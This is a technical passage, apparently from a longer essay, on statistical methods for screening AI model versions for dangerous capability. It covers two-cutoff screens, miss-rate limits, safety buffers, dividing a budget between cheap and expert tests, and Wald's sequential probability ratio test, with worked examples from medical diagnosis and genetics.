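In the second line, the study costs 1, misses a dangerous version 10% of the time, and wrongly flags a safe one as dangerous 2% of the time. Escalation has the lowest expected cost when *q* is between 1.5% and 63%, which corresponds to scores between 0.40 and 2.73. The lower cutoff of 0.40 is higher than the earlier 0.23 because escalating a safe version now carries a small risk of a lasting false alarm.

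Of the 200 versions, the developer flags about three outright and sends 72 to the biologists. This avoids few studies, but it removes the 10% chance that a study would clear a dangerous version scoring above 2.73, as 23% of dangerous versions do.

Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease that measure the protein p-tau217 use two cutoffs, and doctors send patients with results between them for a brain scan or a spinal fluid test. *Cut‐points and gray zones* explains that researchers choose the lower cutoff to reach a target sensitivity and the upper one to reach a target specificity. Stricter targets put more people in this intermediate group. In *Performance of Plasma Phosphorylated tau-217*, 27% of patients had intermediate results with both targets at 95%, and about 61% did at 97.5%. *Plasma p-tau217, quantified by the fully automated LUMIPULSE G platform, outperforms p-tau181* reports an intermediate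 group of 24–29%, with about 5–6% of patients misclassified.

Targets of this kind ignore prevalence, which is a serious weakness when dangerous versions are rare. A 95% specificity target would put the developer's upper cutoff at 1.64. At 5% prevalence, the screen would then flag, on average, 9.5 safe versions outright and only 6.4 dangerous ones.

### Limiting the miss rate instead

*Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) notes that it is often hard to quantify how bad an error is. The developer can instead set a maximum miss rate and minimize false alarms. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in hypothesis testing, the best rule is still a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, but the limit on misses now determines the cutoff. In the example, a screen that may miss 5% of dangerous versions has a cutoff of 0.36 and escalates 36% of safe ones. A 1% limit lowers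 the cutoff to −0.33, and the screen escalates 63% of safe versions.

These cutoffs don't depend on prevalence, so the developer can set them without estimating it. But they still imply a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with running another study. A 5% limit is the best choice if a miss is as bad as running about 78 studies at 5% prevalence, or about 800 studies at 0.5% prevalence. A developer that keeps the same limit in both settings therefore in effect treats a miss as ten times as bad at the lower prevalence.

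Meeting the limit is hard because the developer has to estimate the miss rate from a sample of known dangerous versions. The obvious method is to pick the cutoff that misses 5% of the sample. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a test of this method on 1,000 simulated data sets, using the same two bell curves and limiting the error on the group centered on 0. The true error rate was within the 5% limit only about half the time, because an estimate with no margin is about as likely to be too lax as too strict.

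They choose a cutoff strict enough that the true rate exceeds the limit in at most, say, 5% of samples. For the developer, the strictest cutoff the sample can support is the lowest score among its known dangerous versions. This cutoff breaks a 5% limit only if every version in the sample scores above the 5th percentile of dangerous scores. As with an audit that finds nothing, the probability of that is 0.95^*n* for *n* versions, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. A 1% limit requires 299 versions.

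With exactly 59, the cutoff would average about −0.3, and the screen would escalate about 60% of safe versions, compared with 36% if the developer knew the curves. The developer also can't reuse the versions on which it tuned the scoring method. *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification* (2020) describes this as the main drawback of the approach, because setting cases aside leaves fewer for training.

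Known dangerous cases are often scarce. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the example of mesothelioma, a cancer, where the data set had 31 patients and the method needed 59. Its alternative is to assume a shape for the score distribution and calculate the cutoff from that. This needs fewer cases, but the result depends on how well the assumed curve fits the lowest scores, where there are hardly any data to check the fit.

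A developer might want to limit both misses and false alarms. With the example's curves, no single cutoff keeps both at or below 5%, because the limit on misses requires a cutoff of at most 0.36 and the limit on false alarms requires one of at least 1.64. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) address this problem by letting the classifier leave some cases undecided. They prove that the rule with the fewest undecided cases uses two cutoffs on the likelihood ratio, and they show how to choose cutoffs from data so that both limits hold together with high probability.

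Their error rates count only the cases that get a decision, so a classifier can't look accurate just by leaving many cases undecided. This also makes the error limits stricter. With cutoffs at 0.36 and 1.64, the screen clears 5% of all dangerous versions and leaves 31% of them undecided, so it clears 7.3% of the dangerous versions it decides.

Chan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Step Error-Controlling Classifiers With Application to Cost-Effective Disease Diagnosis*, extend the lemma to a second test. They give a costly biomarker test only to selected patients and keep a neutral zone for those whose classification remains uncertain. The best solution balances the cost of the biomarker against accuracy and the number of uncertain cases. They apply the method to deciding who needs a biopsy for prostate cancer.

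In these designs, a binding limit on misses has the same effect as assigning some cost to each miss, and Laws found that a cap on undecided items is essentially equivalent to raising one of the costs. For instance, if the developer can pay for only 30 studies, the cutoff must rise to 1.19, where the screen catches 79% of dangerous versions. The developer would choose the same cutoff without that limit if each study cost about 6.5 times as much.

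### Choosing the cutoffs together

An expert study also has a cutoff, such as the number of novices who must succeed before the biologists call a version dangerous. The cost rule applies there too, but it uses the prevalence among escalated versions instead of the original 5%. That prevalence depends on the screen's cutoff, and the screen's best cutoff depends on the study's sensitivity, so the developer has to solve for both cutoffs at once.

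Suppose the study's scores also follow two bell curves, far enough apart that one cutoff gives 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and that the two tests err independently given the true state. Suppose also that a miss is as bad as running 100 studies, and a lasting false alarm is as bad as running 20. If the developer adjusts only the screen, its best cutoff is 0.40. If the developer adjusts both tests, the screen's best cutoff rises to 0.50 and the study's becomes more lenient, which raises the study's sensitivity to 94.5% and lowers its specificity to 95.9%.

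| Per 200 versions | Screen adjusted alone | Both adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Expert studies | 75 | 68 |
| Dangerous versions missed | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Lasting false alarms | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Total cost, in studies | 250 | 234 |

Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort*, studied 1,392 adults with a persistent cough, of whom 303 had tuberculosis. They chose the pairs of cutoffs that gave the highest specificity while meeting a required sensitivity of 90%. For a chest X-ray scored by software from 0 to 100, the best cutoff was 28.61 when the X-ray was the only test. It fell to 24.87 when a patient also had to test positive on a blood test, because each test had to miss fewer cases for the pair to reach 90% sensitivity. It rose to 49.68 when a positive result on either test was enough.

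The either-positive rule had the highest specificity, at 79.6% compared with 73.7% for requiring both and 70.3% for the X-ray alone, but about three-quarters of patients would need both tests. The chosen cutoffs also didn't carry over well between countries, with a sensitivity of 100% in India and 62% in the Philippines, although each figure rests on fewer than 30 cases. *Shift adjusted Neyman Pearson classifiers via single index modeling* (Qiu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) proposes a way to adapt a cutoff to a new population using a small sample whose true states are unknown and a little other information. An AI developer has a similar problem whenever it applies last year's cutoff to a new family of models.

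*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to set cutoffs jointly in a chain of language models that sorts documents. A small model reads a short extract and then, if it isn't confident enough, the whole document. If it still isn't confident enough, the document goes to an expensive model. Raising the confidence required at the second step can only reduce disagreement with the expensive model, since more documents reach it. Raising it at the first step can increase disagreement, because the small model sometimes judges a document correctly from the extract but wrongly from the full text.

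He and colleagues therefore test pairs of cutoffs from a grid fixed in advance and choose the cheapest pair that passes a statistical check on the error of the whole chain. If no pair passes, every document goes to the expensive model. The guarantee covers agreement with the expensive model, so it doesn't protect against that model's mistakes.

### A buffer for a capability that grows

So far, we have considered only whether a version is dangerous on the day of its test. But a version in use can become more capable as people find better prompts and tools for it, so it can pass one test and become dangerous before the next. To allow for this, the developer can set an alert threshold, a cutoff below the level of real concern. The distance between the two is called the safety buffer.

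Suppose that concern begins when a version can solve 50% of the automated tasks, that ability grows by 3 points a month, and that tests are four months apart. The measured score has a standard error of 4 points, which is the typical size of its random error. True ability just before the next test will then exceed today's measured score by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the difference will exceed 12 + 2.33 × 4 = 21.3 points only 1% of the time.

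A version that scores below 50 − 21.3 = 28.7% can reach 50% before the next test only if the difference is larger than 21.3 points. With an alert threshold near 29%, the probability of such a miss is therefore at most 1%. In general,

alert threshold = level of concern − expected growth − *z* × standard error,

where *z* is 2.33 for a 1% miss rate and 1.64 for 5%.

The buffer causes false alarms. A version with a true ability of 33% would trigger the alert 86% of the time, although it would reach only 45% by the next test. The developer can shrink the buffer by measuring more precisely or testing more often. Halving the standard error, which takes about four times as many tasks, raises the threshold to 33%. Testing every two months raises it to 35%. Time spent responding to an alert enlarges the buffer. If the expert study takes a month and the version stays in use meanwhile, the developer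 has to allow for five months of growth, and the threshold falls to 26%.

Growth is seldom this predictable. If the monthly rate itself is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1 point, growth over four months has a standard deviation of 4 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points, and the threshold falls to about 25%.

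Estimating growth from recent scores can be even worse. If the developer extrapolates from its last two tests, the error in the latest score counts twice, once in the starting point and once in the estimated growth, which gives the forecast a standard error of 8.9 points. If the estimated growth is again 12 points, the threshold drops to 17%.

A threshold based on the bell curve also gives little protection against sudden jumps. If there is a 5% chance that a new technique adds 25 points between tests, on top of the steady growth of 12, the threshold has to fall to about 10% to keep the miss rate at 1%, which would send many harmless versions to the biologists. The developer would do better to retest after any event that could cause a jump, such as the release of a new tool, than to wait for the next scheduled test.

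## Dividing a budget between cheap and costly tests

The best way to divide a testing budget depends on what the tester wants to learn. A developer might want to find the few dangerous versions in a large batch, estimate how often one version gives dangerous answers, or pick the most capable of several candidates. A division that suits one of these purposes can waste much of the money if used for another.

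### Finding a few bad cases

The wartime draft in the United States provides a simple example of how staging saves money. The authorities wanted to find every recruit with syphilis, which took one laboratory analysis per man. *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943) proposed mixing the blood of several men and analyzing the mixture. If the result is negative, one analysis clears the whole group. If it is positive, the laboratory analyzes each man's blood separately.

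With groups of *n* men and a prevalence of *p*, each man accounts for 1/*n* of a group analysis. He needs another analysis of his own if his group is positive, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The expected number of analyses per man is therefore

1/*n* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At 1% prevalence the best group size is 11, and the formula gives 0.091 + 0.105, or about 0.20 analyses per man. At 10% the best size is 4, and the number of analyses per man rises to 0.59. At 30%, groups of 3 still need 0.99, so pooling saves almost nothing. A bad guess about prevalence can make pooling take more analyses than testing everyone separately. For example, groups of 11 at 25% prevalence would take 1.05 analyses per man.

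The American Red Cross uses this method to screen donated blood for HIV and hepatitis, according to *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016). The paper also notes that Dorfman's procedure can waste one test. If a group is positive and every member but the last has tested negative, the last must be positive, but the laboratory tests that person anyway.

Dorfman ignored laboratory errors. His method also needs a test that can examine a group for less than it costs to examine the members individually. The syphilis test met this condition because it could detect infection even in very diluted blood. An expert study does not, because experts cannot combine eleven model versions and study them as one. But the developer's chain saves money in a similar way, because only the versions that the screen flags need an expert study.

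Dorfman also considered measuring the impurity of chemical batches. A mixture of *n* batches has their average impurity. If the chemist examines the batches separately whenever the mixture exceeds 1/*n* of the permitted limit, no batch over the limit can get through. Like a safety buffer, this rule prevents misses but causes false alarms, and it saves work only when most batches are far below the limit.

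### Searching for rare signals with noisy tests

Geneticists have the same problem on a much larger scale. A genome-wide association study compares people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of genetic markers, only a few of which are connected with the disease. To save money, researchers often tested part of their sample on a commercial chip that covered all the markers, then tested only the promising markers on everyone else. In *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies*, Thomas, Casey and colleagues (2009) put the typical saving at about 50%, with about half the sample in the first stage and about 0.1% of the markers going on to the second.

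In one two-stage design with 500,000 markers, testing a marker cost about 17.5 times as much in the second stage as in the first. The cheapest plan tested 30% of the people in the first stage and carried about 1,850 markers forward. It cost 40% as much as a one-stage study with the same power. The first stage accounted for 87% of the cost, despite its low price per marker, because it covered all 500,000 markers.

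The standard analysis treated the second stage as a replication, so a marker counted only if the second-stage data were significant on their own. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (Skol et al., 2006) showed that analyzing both stages together almost always gives more power, even though the joint test needs a stricter significance level.

Suppose a study splits its people equally between two stages, and a real marker has an expected z-score (the measured effect divided by its standard error) of 4 in each. With a first-stage cutoff of 3.29, about 500 of the 500,000 markers pass by chance, and the real one passes 76% of the time. A replication analysis uses only the second-stage score for the final test, and it needs a cutoff of 3.89 to keep the expected number of false associations at 0.05. The real marker reaches that 54% of the time, so the overall power is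 41%. A joint analysis adds the two scores, divides by √2 and requires a result of 5.33, which gives a power of 57%. A marker that scored 6 in the first stage then needs only about 1.5 in the second, whereas the replication analysis would still require 3.89.

Similarly, the developer can multiply the likelihood ratio of a version's exact task score by that of its study result, instead of recording only that the screen flagged the version. As before, this assumes that the two tests err independently given the true state.

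Thomas and colleagues stress that discoveries from a joint analysis still need to be replicated in an independent study. They also report that many researchers were giving up two-stage designs, partly because chips had become much cheaper. Another reason was that many studies now tested several hypotheses, and a marker that looks useless for one disease may matter for another.

Cai and Sun (2017), in *Optimal Screening and Discovery of Sparse Signals*, developed a general theory of such searches. An early stage should keep the smallest set of cases that contains nearly all the signals, and a late stage should keep the largest set that contains almost only signals. In both, the tester ranks cases by their estimated probability of being a signal. In an early stage, the tester then discards cases from the bottom of the ranking until their probabilities add up to the share of expected signals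 that may be missed. With 10 dangerous versions expected and a 5% limit on misses, the developer would stop when the total reached 0.5.

In one simulation, with about 220 signals among 50,000 cases, this procedure cut the set to fewer than 500 cases and lost about 5% of the signals. The signals were strong, averaging 3.3 standard deviations above the noise. Weak signals need repeated measurement. If the tester wants to keep only one in *γ* of the cases without a signal, Cai and Sun's formula says that the number of measurements per case must exceed

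2 ln *γ* / Δ²,

where Δ is the strength of a signal in a single measurement, in standard deviations.

They applied it to a search for Alzheimer's drugs among 51,840 compounds. If the laboratory can take 4,000 compounds into the second stage, *γ* is about 13, and signals with Δ = 1 need 5.1 measurements, which rounds up to 6. This is optimistic, because the formula describes a limit for extremely large searches. With six measurements, the average score of an active compound is 2.45 standard deviations above the noise. The cutoff that lets through one in 13 inactive compounds is 1.42, so about 15% of active compounds would fall below it. Keeping 95% of them would take ten measurements.

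The actual study had measured every compound three times. When Cai and Sun used one measurement per stage, the first two stages still left 21,311 compounds. The last stage cut these to 67, and Cai and Sun estimated that the search missed 87% of the active compounds.

Measuring each compound more times in the first stage reduces the measurements needed in the second. By their formulas, passing 10,000 compounds to the second stage takes 3.3 measurements of each compound in the first stage and 6.2 in the second, while passing 1,000 takes 7.9 and 1.6. If all measurements cost the same, passing 10,000 is much cheaper because it takes 233,000 measurements in total rather than 411,000. If a second-stage measurement costs ten times as much as a first-stage one, passing 1,000 is cheaper.

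The developer can make the same calculation with a budget of 3,200 units, enough for the 200 screens and 30 studies. If the screen's scores follow the bell curves used earlier, 79% of dangerous versions reach the biologists. Doubling the number of tasks in the screen would cost as much as two studies, leaving 28. If the spread in scores came only from which tasks happened to be in the set, the share would rise to 94%, or to 99% with four times as many tasks and 24 studies. In practice, some of the spread comes from real differences between versions, which extra tasks cannot remove.

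### Estimating a rate

Now suppose the developer wants to know how often a model in use gives dangerous answers. Ordinary requests make up 90% of use, and about 1% of the answers to them are dangerous. Requests about laboratory work make up the other 10%, and about 20% of those answers are dangerous. An expert needs 1 unit of the budget to grade an ordinary answer and 4 units to grade a laboratory answer, and the developer has 1,700 units.

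If the evaluator only wanted to find dangerous answers, it would spend its whole budget on laboratory requests, which yield one dangerous answer per 20 units spent, compared with one per 100 for ordinary requests. It would find about 85 dangerous answers this way. But it would learn nothing about the ordinary requests that make up 90% of the model's use, so it could not estimate the overall rate of dangerous answers.

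For that, let *q* be a category's share of use, *σ* the standard deviation of its grades (about 0.1 for ordinary answers and 0.4 for laboratory ones), *c* the cost of a grade and *n* the number of answers graded. The variance of the estimated overall rate is the sum of *q*²*σ*²/*n* over the categories. Another unit of money buys 1/*c* grades, which lowers a category's term by about *q*²*σ*²/(*n*²*c*). At the best allocation this gain is equal in every category, since otherwise the developer could improve the estimate by moving money from one to another. That makes *n*² proportional to *q*²*σ*²/*c*, so

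*n* is proportional to *qσ*/√*c*.

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) calls this the cost-adjusted Neyman rule. In the example, *qσ*/√*c* is 0.9 × 0.1/1 = 0.09 for ordinary answers and 0.1 × 0.4/2 = 0.02 for laboratory ones, so the developer should grade 900 ordinary answers and 200 laboratory ones.

| Allocation | Ordinary answers | Laboratory answers | Standard error, in percentage points |
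|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-adjusted Neyman rule | 900 | 200 | 0.41 |
| In proportion to use | 1,177 | 131 | 0.44 |
| Equal numbers | 340 | 340 | 0.53 |

The true rate is 2.9%. To match the precision of the Neyman allocation, the developer would need a budget 12% larger if it sampled in proportion to use, and 68% larger if it graded equal numbers from each stratum. But the developer would find only about 49 dangerous answers with the Neyman allocation, compared with 85 with the search.

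The rule requires an estimate of *σ* in advance, usually from a small pilot. A pilot of 50 ordinary answers would probably contain no dangerous ones, so the estimate would be zero and the rule would sample nothing from that category. To prevent this, the developer should set a minimum sample size for each category.

### A cheap grader corrected by experts

Two-phase sampling is another way to estimate the rate. An automated grader scores many answers, and experts grade a random sample of them to correct the grader's estimate. Suppose the grader flags 6% of 10,000 answers. Experts grade 500 of the 10,000, and in that sample the grader's rate is 1.5 percentage points higher than theirs, so the corrected estimate is 4.5%. If the sample is random and the experts are right, the correction removes the grader's bias, however large it is.

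A poor grader can still make the estimate less precise. The variance formula in *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) implies that, with random sampling, the grader helps only if its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the experts' grades. For yes-or-no grades, the mean squared error is the grader's error rate. If 5% of answers are dangerous, the experts' grades have a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the grader helps only if it is wrong less than 4.75% of the time. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is wrong 10% of the time, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring it.

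Shrinking the grader's scores before using them fixes this. With the best amount of shrinkage, the grader never makes the estimate worse for a given number of expert grades. What matters then is whether it is worth its price. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts', and let *r* be the grader's cost per answer divided by an expert's. If the grader scores *N* answers and the experts grade *n* of them, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

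*ρ*²/*N* + (1 − *ρ*²)/*n*.

This has the same form as the variance for two categories of request, so the same square-root rule gives the best division of the money. The resulting variance is (*ρ*√*r* + √(1 − *ρ*²))² times what experts alone would achieve with the same budget. That is an improvement only if

*ρ*² > 4*r*/(1 + *r*)².

| Grader's cost compared with an expert's | Correlation needed to pay for itself |
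|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.20 |
| 1/10 | 0.57 |
| 1/4 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.94 |

This assumes that the developer can collect unlimited answers for free. When 5% of answers are dangerous, the grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a correlation of 0.50 with the experts. At a hundredth of an expert's cost, it saves about 16% of the budget, and even a free grader with that correlation could save only 25%. If 0.5% of answers are dangerous, the correlation falls to 0.18, because nearly all of the grader's flags are false alarms. The grader then saves no money, even at a hundredth of an expert's cost. It would still be a useful screen, since it flags about a tenth of the answers and catches 90% of the dangerous ones.

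Zrnic and Candès improve on random sampling by sending experts more of the answers that the grader is likely to get wrong. Ideally, the probability of choosing an answer is proportional to the expected size of the grader's error on it. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide each correction by that probability, as in the audits of cleared versions. The estimate becomes unstable when the grader is confident and wrong, because a few corrections then have very large weights, so they mix in some uniform random sampling.

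One test of the method used a survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election and a model that predicted people's opinions from their age, education, party and other details. The method needed over 85% fewer responses than a plain random sample to estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging with the same precision. Much of that reduction came from the predictions. Compared with random sampling that used the same predictions, the method needed about 25% fewer responses. For the relationship between age and income in census data, the reductions were about 80% compared with plain random sampling and over 60% compared with random sampling that used the predictions. These figures count only human responses and leave out the cost of the model.

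Choosing respondents by the model's uncertainty can also give worse results than choosing at random, as it did when Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten people. Retraining the model after every 100 responses solved the problem. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) call the approach brittle when the uncertainty estimates are noisy, and propose learning a smooth sampling rule that minimizes the variance. Language models that grade answers can also give unreliable uncertainty estimates, as Jev did when it was confident in wrong verdicts.

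### A guarantee for every category

The overall rate can be low even when one category is dangerous, so the developer may want a separate guarantee for each category. Hait calculates the cost of these guarantees in a simple benchmark with *J* categories of equal weight, cost and spread. The calculation uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks the data.

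If all *N* observations are used to estimate a single average, the width of its interval is proportional to 1/√*N*. With separate guarantees for *J* categories, each category has only *N*/*J* observations, so its interval is √*J* times as wide. Averaging the *J* intervals does not make them narrower, because the combined interval has to allow for errors in the same direction in every category. Each interval also needs a stricter error limit, *α*/*J* instead of *α*, so that all of them hold at once with probability at least 1 − *α*. The interval for the overall average is therefore at least √*J* times as wide as the pooled one, and detecting a given difference takes on the order of *J* times as many observations. For ordinary 95% intervals and four categories, the interval is 2.5 times as wide and detection takes 6.5 times as many observations.

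In Hait's simulation comparing two systems across four unequal categories, a pooled guarantee needed a median of 965 paired tests. The best design with separate guarantees needed 4,520, although the two procedures checked the data at different intervals. Among designs with separate guarantees, how tests were divided between categories mattered much less, with medians from 4,520 to 5,280. A developer should therefore decide which guarantees it needs before deciding how to divide the tests.

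The developer can avoid some of the extra testing if it needs only a single decision on whether to clear a version. Suppose it clears a version only when every category passes its own rule-out test at a 5% error limit. A dangerous version has at least one dangerous category, which would wrongly pass at most 5% of the time, so the developer does not have to divide the 5% among the categories. Hait uses this classical principle to check that a conclusion holds under several possible mixes of use. Each category still needs enough data to pass its own test.

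### Picking one candidate

Sometimes the developer wants only the most capable of several versions, for example because it can afford only one more expert study. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced sequential halving, which splits a fixed budget equally across rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. Suppose the developer has 16 versions and can run 1,920 tasks. Getting down to one version takes four rounds, so each round gets 480 tasks, which the developer divides equally among the remaining versions.

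| Round | Versions remaining | Tasks for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 60 |
| 3 | 4 | 120 |
| 4 | 2 | 240 |

The two finalists each attempt 450 tasks in total, compared with 120 if the developer had divided the tasks equally among all 16 versions. Suppose the best version solves 50% of tasks, its closest rival 45% and the other fourteen 20%. With an equal division, the developer picks the rival about 22% of the time. With sequential halving, this falls to about 7% if the developer ranks versions on their results from all rounds. The advantage is smaller when many versions are nearly as good as the best, because the developer still has to drop eight versions after only 30 tasks each and may drop the best one.

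*An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) describes the method as almost optimal, based on a known lower bound on the error of any fixed-budget method. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) extends it to candidates whose scores have different variances. A developer that does not know what budget it needs can start small and double the budget after each attempt. According to *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), this uses at most twice the budget that would have been enough.

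*On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that halving biases each candidate's average score downward, as one would expect when an unlucky candidate drops out before more tests can raise its average. Retesting on fresh tasks removes this bias, as it does for versions that pass a screen. Halving also returns exactly one version whether the batch contains five dangerous versions or none, so it cannot replace a screen.

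## Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Sequential halving fixes the number of tasks before testing starts. A developer judging a single version can instead decide after each task whether to run another.

Suppose the developer has a harder set of automated tasks, on which a success rate of 5% is acceptable and 15% is concerning. It will tolerate a 5% chance of a false alarm at a true rate of 5%, and a 5% chance of a miss at a true rate of 15%. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test for problems of this kind. The developer starts with a likelihood ratio of 1. After each task, it multiplies the ratio by the result's probability at a 15% success rate divided by its probability at a 5% rate. It flags the version if the ratio reaches an upper boundary *A*, clears it if the ratio falls to a lower boundary *B*, and otherwise runs another task.

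Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying. Each success adds ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.099 to the log ratio, and each failure adds ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.111. For error rates of 5%, Wald's boundaries are *A* = 19 and *B* = 1/19, or ±2.94 on the log scale. Three straight successes bring the total to 3.30, which is enough to flag the version. Clearing it takes at least 27 failures, which bring the total to −3.00 if there are no successes.

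The log ratio depends only on the numbers of successes and failures, so the developer can write out the rule in advance. It begins like this:

| Successes so far | Flag if failures are at most | Clear once failures reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27 |
| 1 | – | 37 |
| 2 | – | 47 |
| 3 | 3 | 57 |
| 4 | 13 | 66 |
| 5 | 22 | 76 |

### Why the boundaries limit the errors

Let *α* be the probability of a false alarm at a 5% success rate and *β* the probability of a miss at 15%. Consider all the sequences of results that end with a flag. Each of them is at least *A* times as probable at 15% as at 5%, because the test flags only when the ratio has reached *A*. The probabilities of these sequences add up to 1 − *β* at 15% and to *α* at 5%. Therefore 1 − *β* ≥ *Aα*, or

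*α* ≤ (1 − *β*)/*A*.

The same argument for sequences that end with a clearance gives *β* ≤ *B*(1 − *α*).

The sequences can have any length, so the argument only requires that the test stops eventually, and the developer doesn't need to know how likely it is to stop after 30 tasks or 300. In the example, 53 failures in a row would end the test from any point between the boundaries. At a 5% success rate, each new block of 53 tasks has a 6.6% chance of being all failures, so the test cannot go on forever. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) proves more generally that the chance of running past *n* observations shrinks geometrically as *n* grows.

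Wald treated the two inequalities as equalities and solved them for the boundaries:

*A* = (1 − *β*)/*α* and *B* = *β*/(1 − *α*).

With both error rates at 5%, these give 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 1/19. The thresholds would be exact if the ratio always landed on a boundary, but it usually goes slightly past one, which is called overshoot. Lehmann (2012), in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*, shows that the approximation can raise the error rates only slightly. In the example, neither rate can exceed 0.05/0.95 = 5.3%, and their sum cannot exceed 10%. A developer that wants a strict 5% limit on each can use *A* = 20 and *B* = 1/20, or ±3.00 on the log scale. Three straight successes or 27 straight failures still end the test.

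The more likely problem is that the test is stricter than the developer asked for, and so takes longer. With boundaries at ±2.94, adding up the probabilities of the possible sequences gives a false-alarm rate of about 3.5% and a miss rate of about 4.8%. The false-alarm rate is further from 5% because a success moves the log ratio by 1.1 and a failure by only 0.11, so a success can overshoot its boundary by more. In a similar example from Lehmann, with success rates of 5% and 17%, the tester asks for a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%, and gets 3.1% and 9.9%.

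A computer can adjust the boundaries until the actual error rates match the intended ones. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) does this for a test of 5% against 15%. Its lower boundary is −2.90, almost the same as Wald's, but its upper boundary is lower than Wald's, at 2.59.

### How long the test runs

Wald also found a simple way to calculate the average length. By Wald's identity,

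average log ratio at the end = average number of tasks × average change per task.

This holds even though the number of tasks is not fixed, because the tester decides whether to run each task before seeing its result. The decision therefore cannot favor tasks that will turn out to be successes.

At a 5% success rate, the log-likelihood ratio changes by an average of 0.05 × 1.099 − 0.95 × 0.111 = −0.0507 per task. If we ignore overshoot, it ends at −2.94 with probability 95% and at +2.94 with probability 5%, so its average final value is −2.65 and the test takes an average of 2.65/0.0507, or about 52 tasks. At a 15% success rate, the average change is +0.0703 per task and the average final value is +2.65, which gives an average of about 38 tasks.

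A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs 93 tasks, according to Novikov and colleagues, and flags the version at nine or more successes. The usual bell-curve approximation gives 90 tasks. Compared with the fixed-size test, sequential testing saves about 44% of the tasks on an acceptable version and 59% on a concerning one.

Overshoot reduces these savings somewhat. With Wald's boundaries, the actual averages are about 55 and 44 tasks. With the adjusted boundaries, they fall back to roughly 52 and 38, so the simple formula is quite accurate for a test whose actual error rates are 5%. In Lehmann's example, the formula gives 30 tasks at the lower rate and 25 at the higher one, while the true averages are 31.4 and 30.0, compared with 57 for a fixed-size test.

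The same formulas give the amount of extra testing that a stricter limit on misses requires. If the developer cuts the miss rate from 5% to 1% and leaves the false-alarm rate alone, the lower boundary moves to −4.55, and clearing a version takes at least 41 failures. The average test length rises from 52 to 82 tasks for an acceptable version, but only from 38 to 41 for a concerning one.

### In what sense the test is optimal

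No other test with the same error rates has a shorter average length under either hypothesis. Wald had conjectured this, and Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved it. The theorem has these premises:

- There are only two hypotheses, and each one fully specifies the probabilities of the results. Here they are a success rate of exactly 5% and a success rate of exactly 15%.
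- Under each hypothesis, the observations are independent and all have the same distribution.
- The test starts between its boundaries, so *B* < 1 < *A*.
- The rival test has error rates no higher than the actual error rates of Wald's test, and its average length is finite under both hypotheses.

The result holds against any other test, sequential or not. *The sequential probability ratio test* calls this unexpectedly strong, because one might have thought a tester could shorten the test under one hypothesis by accepting a longer one under the other.

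The theorem compares tests by their actual error rates, which can differ from the rates the tester specified. In Lehmann's example, a plan found by trial and error has a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and a miss rate of 9.7%, both within the limits. It averages 30.5 and 26.1 tasks, compared with 31.4 and 30.0 for Wald's boundaries. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the false-alarm rate with Wald's boundaries is only 3.1%.

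The proof assigns a monetary cost to a miss, a false alarm and each task, and starts with some probability that the version is concerning. After every result, the tester updates that probability and, as with the two-cutoff screen, compares the expected costs of clearing the version, flagging it and running one more task. The expected cost of running one more task is the cost of the task itself plus the expected cost of acting as well as possible afterward. The tester should continue only while the expected benefit of one more task exceeds the cost of that task.

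That is never the case when the tester is nearly certain, so the best rule is to continue testing while the probability stays within some middle range. In Coleman's numerical example, the tester continues while the probability is between 0.35 and 0.57. When the price of an observation doubles, the range shrinks to 0.41–0.54.

The range stays the same throughout the test. The tester cannot recover money already spent, and the supply of tasks is unlimited, so a tester who has reached a probability of 30% after 50 tasks faces the same choice as one who starts at 30%. The current odds are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so fixed limits on the probability amount to fixed limits on the ratio, which makes Wald's test the cheapest rule.

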